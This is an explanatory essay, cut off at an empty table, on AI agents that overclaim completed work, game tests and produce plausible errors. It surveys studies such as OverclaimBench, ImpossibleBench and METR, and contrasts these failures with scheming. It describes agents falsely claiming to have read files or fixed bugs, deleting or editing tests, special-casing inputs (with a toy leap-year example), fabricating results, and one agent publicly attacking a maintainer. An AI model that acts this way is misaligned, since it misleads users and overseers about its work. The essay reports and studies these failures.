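# Careless AI Work at Scale: How Overclaiming, Shortcuts and Plausible Errors Could Cause Serious Harm

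## What is careless AI work, and how does it differ from scheming?

Careless AI work falls short of what someone asked for because the AI system cut corners or made a mistake, not because it had a hidden long-term goal. Examples include claiming to have read a document it never opened and writing code only to pass a test. Much AI safety research concerns scheming, in which an AI system deliberately deceives its overseers to pursue a hidden long-term goal. The two can look alike from outside, since both may leave a false statement in a finished report, but they call for different remedies. Researchers disagree about which cases count as which.

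### Agents, transcripts and graders

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a file reader, a terminal or a browser. The model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it and returns the result, and the model reads that result before writing its next command. The loop may run for minutes or for many hours. At the end the agent writes a final report to the user, often only a few paragraphs long. The transcript is the full record of the run, including every action, tool result and message. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the report and the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of things when the agent stops. In its example, a flight-booking agent's last message tells the customer that the booking went through, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. A user who reads only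 the final report sees neither the transcript nor the outcome.

Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This training often gives one reward for an entire run, as *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) points out. If the grader cannot tell a run that skipped a step from one that completed it, both get the same reward.

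### Three forms of careless work

Suppose a company gives an agent three jobs: review all 40 files of its billing software for security flaws, fix a bug that charges some customers twice, and explain where the bug came from. (The company is fictitious.)

An agent overclaims when it reports an action or a level of completion that its own transcript contradicts. For example, it might open 31 files and report that it reviewed all 40, which anyone with the transcript could check by counting the files. In the tests behind *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, agents left at least one file they had to review untouched in 67.9% of runs.

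The agent then turns to the bug that charges customers twice. The company's test checks only one sample customer's invoice, so the agent adds a line that returns the right total for that customer's number. The test passes, but the bug still charges every other customer twice. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score from a test or grader in a way its designers did not intend, without doing the task.

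For the third job, the agent writes that slow connections made customers' browsers send some payments twice. The explanation is plausible, and the write-up includes a chart, but the real cause was a change to the database a week earlier. The transcript may not contradict the write-up, because the agent did run the queries it describes, so someone has to redo part of the investigation to find the error. Explaining a bug is still fairly manageable. A plausible wrong answer can go unnoticed much longer in a hard-to-check task, which has no reliable automatic test, may divide experts, and needs more than a quick review.

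Real cases are harder to classify. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work to a shared repository and reported "Done." The user's request concerned a branch in a contributor's separate copy of the project, but the agent had pushed to a different branch in the main copy, so the changes never reached the right place. In another case, the task required the same database indexes for new, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests of the indexes passed and the agent announced that all tasks were complete, but under one condition its code exited before creating them. This could be an overclaim or an ordinary bug that the tests missed, depending on what information the agent had when it reported that it was finished.

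### One gap, three explanations

The agent may have left the nine files unread because the tool that lists files cut its list off at 31, and the agent treated the list as complete. Its report would then be an honest error, because it matched the agent's mistaken understanding of the task.

Alternatively, the agent may have had the information about the nine unread files and still written a report that looked finished. A learned tendency to make work look successful, whether or not it is, would produce such a report. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls this tendency "apparent-success-seeking". Any aim involved ends with the task, and the unread files aren't part of a larger plan.

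Under scheming there is such a plan. The system represents the gap, represents what its overseers would do if they knew, and leaves the files unread because file 36 contains a flaw that would let it into the company's servers next month. ("Represents" is meant thinly here. It requires information inside the system that affects what the system does, and implies nothing about consciousness.)

The final report is the same whether the cause is honest error, apparent-success-seeking or scheming, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. A truncated file list in the transcript would suggest honest error. Honest errors should also sometimes make an agent undersell its work, while apparent-success-seeking should mostly produce errors that make its work look better than it is. Apparent-success-seeking should also get worse where graders have trouble telling good work from bad. Scheming should produce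 lapses across many tasks that all serve one goal, and the agent should actively conceal them when somebody gets close to discovering them.

The easiest test is to ask, "Did you read all 40 files?" An agent with a wrong picture of the task will answer yes. A scheming agent has a reason to keep claiming that it did. An agent that immediately answers "no, 31" evidently had access to the information and was not trying to hide it, which fits apparent-success-seeking best. The test is not conclusive, however. The question may prompt the model to recheck its transcript, in which case the admission shows only that the gap was discoverable. A scheming system could also admit a small lapse to hide a larger one.

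### Greenblatt's account of Opus 4.5 and 4.6

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, gives the fullest informal description of apparent-success-seeking, based on Greenblatt's own use of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He wrote that on large or loosely specified tasks, the models oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. They tend to skip the tricky parts, where failure would be noticeable and success would be hard to verify.

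Greenblatt's most detailed case is a refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it is for. He wanted Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can start one operation and carry on with others while it waits, and to make the program interruptible at various points. The model first wrote a plan that covered the changes and the testing. It then added asynchronous versions of most functions, but left the program running on the old ones, built none of the interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests passed trivially because the code they ran had not changed. In its report, the model described the result as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. It did not mention the gap when Greenblatt asked how things worked, but when he asked whether it had actually implemented the refactor, it said it had not. After he explicitly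 told it to remove the old versions, it removed only some of them and again did not report what was left to do.

In the second, simpler case, Greenblatt had an AI set up some new development machines with an existing script. The script failed and printed errors, but the AI reported the task as done. He discovered the failure when he tried to use the machines. When asked about it, the AI turned out to have a record of the failure.

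This also happened when a different agent had cheated. Greenblatt had several agents work in parallel on improving a score, then asked another model to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach was blatantly cheating, but the merging model did not flag it. The model identified the cheating at once when he asked, but by then he had spent time tuning the merged result.

Greenblatt suspects that all of this comes from a jumble of learned habits and motivated reasoning, rather than coherent hostile goals or deliberate sabotage. He mainly blames poor grading of hard-to-check work during training. He also wrote that he had not seen Anthropic's models lie "directly, clearly, and in an obviously intentional way." But one of his own examples may contradict this. His setup let the agent stop only after it stated that it had thoroughly completed the task and the whole checklist,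 and the agent sometimes said so when it was false. He calls this a lie, but nobody can tell from the output whether it was intentional.

He is similarly careful about the confessions. A prompt admission is reassuring because the model does not defend the falsehood, but it also suggests that the model may "know at some level" that it has not finished. When he pressed Opus 4.5 on its excuses for stopping, it agreed that it had been looking for a way out. He gives this little weight because he thinks the model's insight into its own workings is probably not much better than another AI's reading of the same transcript.

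All of this is one person's experience, and Greenblatt uses these models in an unusual way. He favours very difficult tasks that are hard to check, and often runs agents for long periods with no human involved. He expects people who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming to see far less of this behaviour. He acknowledges that his comparison of the two models is also shaky. Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly unfinished, but he attributes most of that to its larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). He also saw it cheat more, possibly because he had started giving it tasks where cheating was more likely.

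### How laboratory staff and other users replied

A laboratory employee, whom a later commenter calls Sam, replied at length in the comments under *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Sam, one of the people Greenblatt was arguing against, accepted the description and agreed that the behaviour was more common than they had thought. But Sam argued that a few years earlier, one could reasonably have expected models this capable to seek power, subvert their own training or strategically hide their mistakes, and current models do not seem to. In Sam's view, the faults Greenblatt found operate at the level of learned heuristics, which makes them easier to detect, and they mostly make the models less useful. Sam still considered them serious, particularly if developers hand difficult safety research to such models.

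Greenblatt agreed with much of this but found it less reassuring. He thought that in mid-2024 he would have put the chance of scheming in models at about this level at roughly 2%, so he learned little from its absence. The two largely agree on what the models do, and their main disagreement seems to be over how surprising it should be that the models do nothing worse. Another commenter agreed with Sam about scheming and also worried that, although developers are making progress on the less adversarial faults, people are putting AI into higher-stakes work faster than those faults are shrinking.

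Users reported similar problems in the comments. One said that several times a week Opus 4.6 would break something and call the newly failing test a "pre-existing failure", almost never checking whether that was true. The same user had watched it add a new version of a function beside the old one, move some of the code across and declare the refactor complete, which is close to Greenblatt's anecdote. People with complaints are more likely to comment on a post like this, so the thread is weak evidence of how often these problems occur. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 within days, and one commenter found it better at finishing whole tasks.

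Commenters in the thread questioned whether motive is the right thing to ask about. A reader on the Redwood Research site asked how to distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that cannot assess it accurately. Greenblatt concedes that the split is unclear for many of his examples. Wei Dai, another commenter, suggested that inability might be the more serious safety problem. Users can notice an agent that does not try, because it falls short even on easy tasks, but an agent that tries and fails on a hard problem may produce an answer that looks right to its users and to itself.

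### When careless work gets counted as scheming

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, looked for scheming outside the laboratory. The team collected posts from October 2025 to March 2026 on the social network X in which people shared screenshots or links of AI misbehaviour. An automated screen left 183,420 posts. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each one from 0 to 9 on the strength of its evidence. After removing duplicates, the team had 698 incidents that scored 5 or more. About three quarters of them (516) scored exactly 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

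The team called these incidents "scheming-related", a deliberately broad term. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but an incident could count if it showed only misalignment or only concealment. In the top-scoring incident, an agent publicly attacked a volunteer maintainer in a blog post after he rejected its code. Common Dreams (2026), a news site, left out "related" and reported nearly 700 "incidents of scheming."

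Some of the incidents are false claims of finished work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list two of them under "strategic deception", which their taxonomy treats as scheming proper. In one, an AI invented the results of a trading test it had never run. In the other, a coding agent called CofounderGPT repeatedly claimed to have fixed a dashboard and then made up data to support the claim. According to Common Dreams, CofounderGPT explained that it had been rushing "so you'd stop being angry." If that is true, its goal was to get through the conversation, but an explanation that a model produces after an accusation is weak evidence of why it acted.

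The scoring rules were meant to exclude simple mistakes. They required the scoring model to choose "mundane error" when in doubt, and on a sample of 52 posts its scores agreed well with those of two human experts. But the rules offered a choice between mundane error and scheming-related behaviour, and apparent-success-seeking is neither. Fabricating a result to look finished is worse than a simple mistake, so it gets classed as scheming-related even if the agent has no goal beyond the task. The agreement between the model and the experts doesn't resolve this problem, because they all applied the same rules.

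Models do not reliably admit gaps when asked, although Greenblatt and Sam both describe them doing so. In one incident in the collection, a user reported that Opus 4.6 claimed to have saved files to disk when it had only kept their contents in its context window. The user asked it twice to verify this, and both times it confirmed that the files were there. The data disappeared when the system condensed the conversation to make room. The case does not establish scheming, since a model that confuses text in its context with text on a disk would give the same answers in good faith.

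Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to establish scheming conclusively in any individual incident, and that the line between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals is blurred. Their monthly count of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, which Common Dreams presented as AI models scheming nearly five times as often. The study cannot show this, because nobody knows how many agent runs took place in either month, and more people were using agents by the end.

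## How often do AI agents report work they did not do?

A collection of social media posts cannot show how often agents report work they did not do, because the total number of runs is unknown. Researchers have instead measured rates by setting agents tasks and checking every attempt, and by sampling logs of real coding sessions. In about 6% of all runs of simulated customer-service tasks, agents claimed a success that had not happened. In about 55% of runs that involved reviewing large collections of files, they gave a misleading account of what they had read. Of the reports sampled from real coding sessions, 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. Much of the difference between these figures comes from what each study counts.

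### File reviews in OverclaimBench

The 55% comes from OverclaimBench, a benchmark that researchers at Tara Research, Mila and Cohere introduced in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. Three of its five tasks are code reviews, in which the agent audits the security of a billing service, checks a company's cloud configuration, or decides whether a payments service is ready for release. In the other two, the agent turns a software team's backlog into a plan for the next few weeks, or vets a collection of mathematical proofs. Each task involves between 100 and 519 files and asks for a one-page brief, with a note on how the agent scoped its review.

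The team tested twelve models. Eight were proprietary and ran in their developers' own command-line programs. The other four were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and ran in Anthropic's program, Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. Every task's files fit within the context window of every proprietary model, so those models did not leave files unread for lack of room.

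To measure coverage, a program looks for lines of text that occur in only one file. It counts a file as touched if any such line appears in the results of the agent's tool calls, so a search that returns one line from a file of several hundred is enough. Even under this generous rule, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). In 17.8% of the runs where the agent touched every file, it read less than half of the lines.

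Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each incomplete run's report with the list of files the agent had touched. The report falsely claimed a complete review in 409 runs, failed to disclose the gap in 213, and disclosed it in 152. The team counts both false claims and undisclosed gaps as misleading, so 80.4% of incomplete runs had misleading reports. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, the smallest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. When the team had the judge repeat each verdict eight times, the verdicts were unanimous in 91% of cases. Most disagreements were over whether a report had made a false claim or only failed to disclose the gap.

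Some of the false claims are flagrant. Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proofs in full when it had opened one. Others are closer to the truth and possibly harder to catch. Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read all 221 modules of the payments service, "not a sample", when it had opened 175. It found three of the four defects the team had planted there, and the fourth was in a file it never opened.

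Strictly, only the 409 false claims are overclaims, because a report that doesn't state its coverage contradicts nothing in the transcript. But an undisclosed gap can mislead readers just as much. GPT-5.6-terra accurately reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" and traced all 61 registered API routes. A reader would naturally assume that it had also read the modules, but it had left 85 of them unopened. Grok-4.6 had 54 undisclosed gaps and only 8 false claims.

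Agents that left gaps in their reviews missed more of the planted defects. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4%, those that left a gap without disclosing it missed 42.0%, and those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%, about 1.8 times the rate for full coverage. Agents that admitted the gap had the highest miss rate, 76.8%, although their users knew that the review was partial. Their rate was higher because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot. The mix of easy and hard tasks also affects the other rates, so the factor of 1.8 is not a clean measure of the harm from a false claim.

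### What happened when agents delegated

Some agents hand part of a job to subagents, which are other model instances that work separately and report back. A second OverclaimBench experiment tested whether this helps. Six Claude and GPT models did the same five tasks, with prompts that either required or forbade subagents. Each combination had 20 runs, for a total of 1,200.

Delegation made the reviews better. On average, the agents touched 97.3% of files, up from 86.9%, and reported 69.6% of the planted defects, up from 49.9%. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

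The team concludes that subagents increase coverage without improving honesty. That fairly describes the incomplete runs, but a user who reads every report would still see fewer misleading ones with subagents, 183 instead of 276 by the study's counts. The incomplete runs with subagents also differ from those without, since delegation presumably let agents finish the easier cases. With subagents, Opus 5 had only six incomplete reviews left. A main agent that trusts its subagents may also pass on a false claim in good faith. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Opus 5 that the model can relay subagents' claims without verifying them, as *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* notes.

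### Why these rates do not carry over to other tasks

OverclaimBench makes thorough review difficult by using large collections, nested folders and defects whose evidence is spread across several files. It does so partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour being studied. The 67.9% is therefore how often agents left files unread in tasks designed partly to elicit that behaviour. The paper warns against generalising its rates to all agentic work.

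They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models, although Opus 5 had the lowest misleading rate of the twelve. There were also only five tasks, and repeating each one 20 times does not make the set more varied. Still, I think it is safe to conclude that in any long review, a claim of full coverage from one of these models is weak evidence of full coverage.

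### Failed tasks that agents reported as successes

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) defines a false success as a run in which the agent claims to have completed the task but the state of the system shows otherwise, as when a flight booking never reached the database.

Most of the data come from tau2-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Advani sorted the 1,730 failures among 9,876 runs by eight recent model families, using the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "has been" followed by a completed action counted as a claim of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" as an honest failure. Human labels agreed with this sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200. The agent claimed success in 616 of the failed runs, which is 35.6% of the failures and 6.2% of all runs.

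The rate depended heavily on the setting. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed shop tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the state of the system independently, which Advani suggests may suppress false claims. But telecom was the only domain of that kind, so some other difference could equally explain its low rate.

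Advani found a much higher figure in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs in simulated email, payment and shopping apps. The agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database when it stops, so nobody has to interpret its prose. It wrote "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry. The models were old (GPT-4o and its contemporaries), and the count excludes 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without writing an entry.

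False success is a broader category than overclaiming. An agent that misunderstood the customer's request and made the wrong change may report success in good faith, with nothing in its transcript to contradict the report.

### Reports from real coding sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions that developers had made public. The sessions came from 1,639 code repositories and were recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. The team used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done, then ran a second pass that discarded almost half of them as poorly supported. Expert readers reviewed a sample of 200 from the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% of the sample genuine.

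Inaccurate self-reporting accounted for 22.58% of the episodes. Typically the agent said that a feature worked or that an upload or test had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed otherwise. The only more common complaints were that the agent had broken an explicit instruction and that it had misread what the developer wanted.

The 22.58% is a share of all episodes, not of sessions. It comes to roughly 3,640 episodes, or fewer than 18 for every 100 sessions. This surely undercounts false reports, because an episode exists only if the developer noticed the problem and complained about it in the chat. Agents rarely brought up the problem themselves. Among the episodes of all kinds that visibly ended in a fix, the agent corrected itself in 3%, and the developer had to push back in 91%.

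*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, a study by researchers from Peking University and Microsoft, found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 reports of actual work (37.24%), and 100 of those 162 reports contained more than one. The researchers drew 500 sessions at random from *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset that Baumann and colleagues built from the terminal sessions of developers who had agreed to share them, and took one report from each session that had one. One researcher compared every report with the agent's records, and another checked the result.

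A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they could establish. Some unfaithful claims may therefore be true, but the agent had no grounds for them. The absence of a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful.

To find out what such claims look like, the same researchers studied a different set, 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They sorted them into four categories, and a few claims fell into more than one:

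- Overstated task success made up 69.3%. The agent announces that something is complete or works when a part is missing or it fails under some condition.
- Misreported observations made up 13.3%. The agent gets a number, an action or a test result wrong.
- Faulty technical explanations made up 12.4%. The agent presents a guess about a cause as established, or states a rule about a tool that is false.
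- Misattributed evidence made up 8.3%. In one case an agent reported its new fix as "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check of the previous version.

Even a small error can create work. One agent added four items to a six-item to-do list and reported that the list had grown from 6 to 14. When the user asked how that could be, the agent recounted, found ten, and corrected the project's status file. The correction then had to go through a pull request (a proposed change to the shared code) before it reached the user.

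On average, dealing with a challenged claim took 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of the agent's time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.57 minutes, but one case in ten took more than half an hour. These numbers leave out the time users spent reading, thinking and testing between messages. They also cover only claims that somebody caught, and the burden from unchallenged claims is unknown and could be larger.

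These two field studies are not fully independent. Tang and colleagues included an earlier release of the SWE-chat data in their collection, and the Peking University and Microsoft researchers started from Tang's annotations to find challenged claims. Both studies also draw heavily on one company's products. Claude models produced 94.9% of the SWE-chat responses that Tang and colleagues could attribute to a model.

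### What users complain about

For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI and looked for accounts of agents that handled a delegated task in a way the user had not expected. They developed a taxonomy of 23 kinds of failure from samples of the posts, then used a language model to apply it to the whole collection, finding 6,623 reported failures. "Execution misrepresentation", in which the agent reports actions it never took, made up 679 of them, or 10.3%. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise. The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was of agents that kept running without making progress.

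Mittal and colleagues say these counts do not measure how often failures happen, since people post about what annoys or surprises them. They checked this by asking 73 experienced users to read short scenarios and say which failures they had encountered. How often a failure appeared on Reddit barely predicted how many of these users had encountered it.

The same users expected more serious kinds of failure to be harder to notice, and they rated misreported actions as both serious and hard to notice. If they are right, any count that relies on complaints will miss many of the most serious false reports.

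### Why the figures differ

| Source | What the percentage is a share of | Share with a false or misleading report | Who or what detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* | File reviews that left a file untouched | 80.4% | A program that tracks files, then a judge model |
| Advani | Failed customer-service runs | 35.6% | The final database state and the agent's wording |
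| *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* | Sampled reports from real sessions | 37.2% | Researchers who read the records |
| Tang and colleagues | Problems that developers objected to | 22.6% | The developer, then a labelling model |
| Mittal and colleagues | Failures that users described on Reddit | 10.3% | The user, then a labelling model |

The 80.4% and 35.6% figures cover only runs in which something had already gone wrong. Over all runs, they fall to 55% and 6%. A coding report contains about six checkable claims on average, and the 37.2% is the share of reports with at least one bad claim, even if that claim is only a wrong count.

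Agents fail more often on harder tasks, so they have more failures to misreport. They fell short in two thirds of the OverclaimBench runs but in fewer than a fifth of the customer-service runs. It is less clear whether difficulty also makes an agent more likely to misreport a given failure. Advani found that agents falsely reported success in more of their failures on the easier tasks, where they declared themselves done after a minimal look around. METR, which tests frontier models, found cheating concentrated in its hardest tasks, but cheating is not quite the same as false reporting.

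The 37.2% figure is probably the most relevant for someone who uses a coding agent at work, because it comes from a random sample of ordinary sessions and does not depend on the user having noticed a problem.

### Are the rates falling?

Developers publish some evidence of their own in system cards, which describe a new model's test results. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 compares the largest version, Sol, with its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave both models the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations, had each write the next reply, and used a judge model to label the replies. Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5.

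This improvement is encouraging but not very firm. OpenAI tested many behaviours at a loose significance threshold without correcting for the number of comparisons. When it checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the result with that model's real traffic, the typical error was a factor of 1.5, which is larger than the improvement. Comparing one simulation with another should cancel some of that error, but not necessarily all.

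The results are worse for coding. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things that a reasonable user would strongly object to. OpenAI also reports cases of cheating and fabricated research results. In one, Sol changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. When someone challenged the claim, it turned out that the script had only inserted the known answer.

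OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. The highest rate in its chart is about a quarter of one percent of coding tasks, according to Transformer's news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But the chart covers serious misbehaviour, and OpenAI classes most overclaiming as low in severity, so the chart would leave out most overclaiming.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* mentions that Anthropic also scores "false completion claims" in its system cards for the Claude 5 models. Each company grades its own models, so such scores are better for comparing a model with its predecessor than with a competitor's model.

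Outside tests are less encouraging. OpenAI began training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure after o3, an earlier model, made false claims about its own actions. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change, but in OverclaimBench they still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models tended to leave fewer gaps in their reviews but did not disclose them more often.

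Tang and colleagues found that in real coding sessions, developers' objections of all kinds became less frequent per message between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of them were about agents inaccurately reporting their own work. Part of that growth may come from a shift towards terminal agents, which draw more of these complaints than agents built into a code editor. The rise was not statistically significant within either group. Because objections became less frequent overall, the larger share does not show whether false reports became more or less common per message.

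## How can code pass its tests without doing the job?

A test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Tests cover only a few examples of what the code should do, so code can get every example right and still fail on everything else. When researchers gave AI agents tasks that no honest solution could pass, several leading 2025 models still passed about half of them. Other code passes its tests honestly but is incomplete or too messy for a software project to accept.

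### A function and three tests

Suppose a company wants a function that determines whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that years divisible by 100 are not, unless they are also divisible by 400. A programmer turns this requirement into three tests:

```
assert is_leap_year(2024) == True
assert is_leap_year(2023) == False
assert is_leap_year(1900) == False
```

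An agent that can read the tests could write a function whose only line is `return year == 2024`. The function would pass all three tests but give the wrong answer for 2028. Programmers call this special-casing, because the code recognises the tested inputs instead of applying the rule.

A different agent might apply the first two parts of the rule and forget the third. Its code also passes. (In the table, `year % 4` means the remainder after dividing the year by 4.)

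| What the function returns | Three tests | 2028 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `year == 2024` | Pass | Wrong | Wrong |
| `year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0` | Pass | Right | Wrong |
| The full rule | Pass | Right | Right |

A fourth test, for the year 2000, would catch both faulty versions. But an agent that can read the new test can add 2000 to its special cases, so a test the agent cannot see is much harder to game.

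If the agent can edit the tests, it can more easily get the crude rule "divisible by 4" to pass, by deleting the test for 1900 or changing its expected answer to `True`. Anthropic saw Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models, delete failing tests during training instead of fixing the underlying problem. The model also sometimes made up missing input data and carried on as if someone had supplied it.

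Simulating a component is a subtler shortcut. Suppose the company's calendar must also fetch public holidays from a government website, and the agent writes a stand-in that always returns the same ten dates. Programmers routinely use stand-ins while they work on other parts, but it is wrong to deliver one as the real thing. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes this happening when he had models build working attacks on software. It was often reasonable to simulate some steps at first, but the models sometimes presented mostly simulated results as full successes.

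Finally, the agent can write a correct function that the tests call, while the calendar still calls the old one. The tests then pass, but the calendar is still wrong. Greenblatt's failed refactoring had the reverse problem, because its tests still ran the old code.

### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

On an ordinary task, a pass could come from a real solution or from a shortcut, and somebody has to read the code to tell which. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by altering the tests so that they contradict the written specification. Any pass then means that the agent departed from the specification.

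They started from the benchmarks LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems reported in real open-source projects. A language model altered the tests in two ways. A "one-off" change replaces a single expected answer, as if the first leap-year test now required `False` for 2024. A "conflicting" change keeps the original test and adds a second one that requires the opposite, so no ordinary function can satisfy both. For SWE-bench, they discarded any altered test that passed with the original human fix or with no change to the code. The final set had 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks, each in both versions.

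The agents could read and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times, with feedback on what had failed. Their instructions told them to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, OpenAI's o3 passed 49%, and all eight models averaged 38%. The agents cheated much less on the puzzles, with GPT-5 passing only 2.9% of the one-off version. More capable models generally cheated more, although Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

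The models differed more in how they cheated than in how often. On the conflicting tasks, editing the tests accounted for over 79% of the Claude models' cheating. OpenAI's models also special-cased inputs, counted calls so that the same input could give different results, and redefined what "equal" means. In one task, the tests required a single error code to equal two different pieces of text. GPT-5 passed both tests by wrapping the error code in an object programmed to count as equal to any text, a workaround that could not have come from misunderstanding the specification.

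### What changes the rate

The prompt's wording greatly affected how often the models cheated on the puzzles. With a loose prompt, both GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the conflicting ones. The loosest prompt contradicted itself by telling the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests, so some of those passes might count as obeying half the instruction. But the rate stayed above 85% when Zhong and colleagues removed the words about passing all the tests. It fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3 under the strictest prompt, which told the model to stop when it found a flawed test and not to shape its code around the tests.

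On SWE-bench the same kind of strictness helped much less. GPT-5's rate of 54% already reflects a strict prompt, and a looser one raised it only to 66%. Three changes to the setup also mattered:

- Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but the agents then also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.
- Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and did not hurt honest performance as much. It did nothing about special-casing.
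- Letting the agent flag a faulty task for a human and end the run lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It made much less difference to Opus 4.1.

The last result suggests that agents cheated partly because they had no other way to end the task. In the standard setup, an agent that reported the contradiction got its failed submission back and had to continue.

These percentages don't measure how often agents cheat on tasks they could do honestly. Agents do cheat on some of those tasks. The researchers checked a number of suspicious passes on the unaltered benchmarks and found that most were cheating. Impossible tasks also turn up by accident. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an essay on why training might produce this behaviour, cites an OpenAI audit in which 18.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks examined had tests for functions the problem description never mentioned.

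Agents cheated more on impossible versions of easy SWE-bench tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones, whereas METR found that cheating clusters in its hardest tasks. The results probably differ because they measure different things. An impossible task has no honest solution, however easy the original was, but an agent still has to understand the code well enough to get around the test, which is easier when the original task was easy. In METR's tasks, the difficulty itself keeps the agent from finding an honest solution.

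### Claude Mythos Preview

The models in *ImpossibleBench* are all from 2025. The most cited figure for a 2026 model comes from Anthropic's own test, in which Claude Mythos Preview cheated on about 20% of impossible coding tasks even when clearly told not to. That test differs from *ImpossibleBench*, so the figure is not directly comparable with GPT-5's 54%.

Anthropic writes in Mythos Preview's system card that the model cheated less than all of the company's previous models, both with and without an instruction not to cheat. A chart caption in the card calls the rates "slightly lower". The card's text doesn't give the rates, but *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card, lists the chart's values as 37.5% without the instruction and 20.0% with it, compared with 45.0% and 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

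In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt also puts the rate at about 20%. He calls this similar to earlier models and finds it somewhat alarming, because he assumes Anthropic has been trying to reduce it. If the summary reports the chart correctly, the rate fell from 37.5% to 20.0%, so "similar" is too harsh unless he was comparing Mythos Preview with some other model. Either way, cheating on one impossible task in five is a lot for a model that had been told not to cheat.

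The improvement was larger on tasks that involve clicking through ordinary computer programs. For example, a model might be asked to forward an email that does not exist. It should tell the user the email is missing, but it could take a shortcut by writing the email itself and forwarding that. When instructed not to take such shortcuts, Mythos Preview still did so in 3.8% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 31.6%, according to *Section 4a*.

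### How far cheating distorted one measurement

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates it from over a hundred programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. In some runs, Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally scores such runs as failures, but it also calculated the results of treating them differently.

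| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
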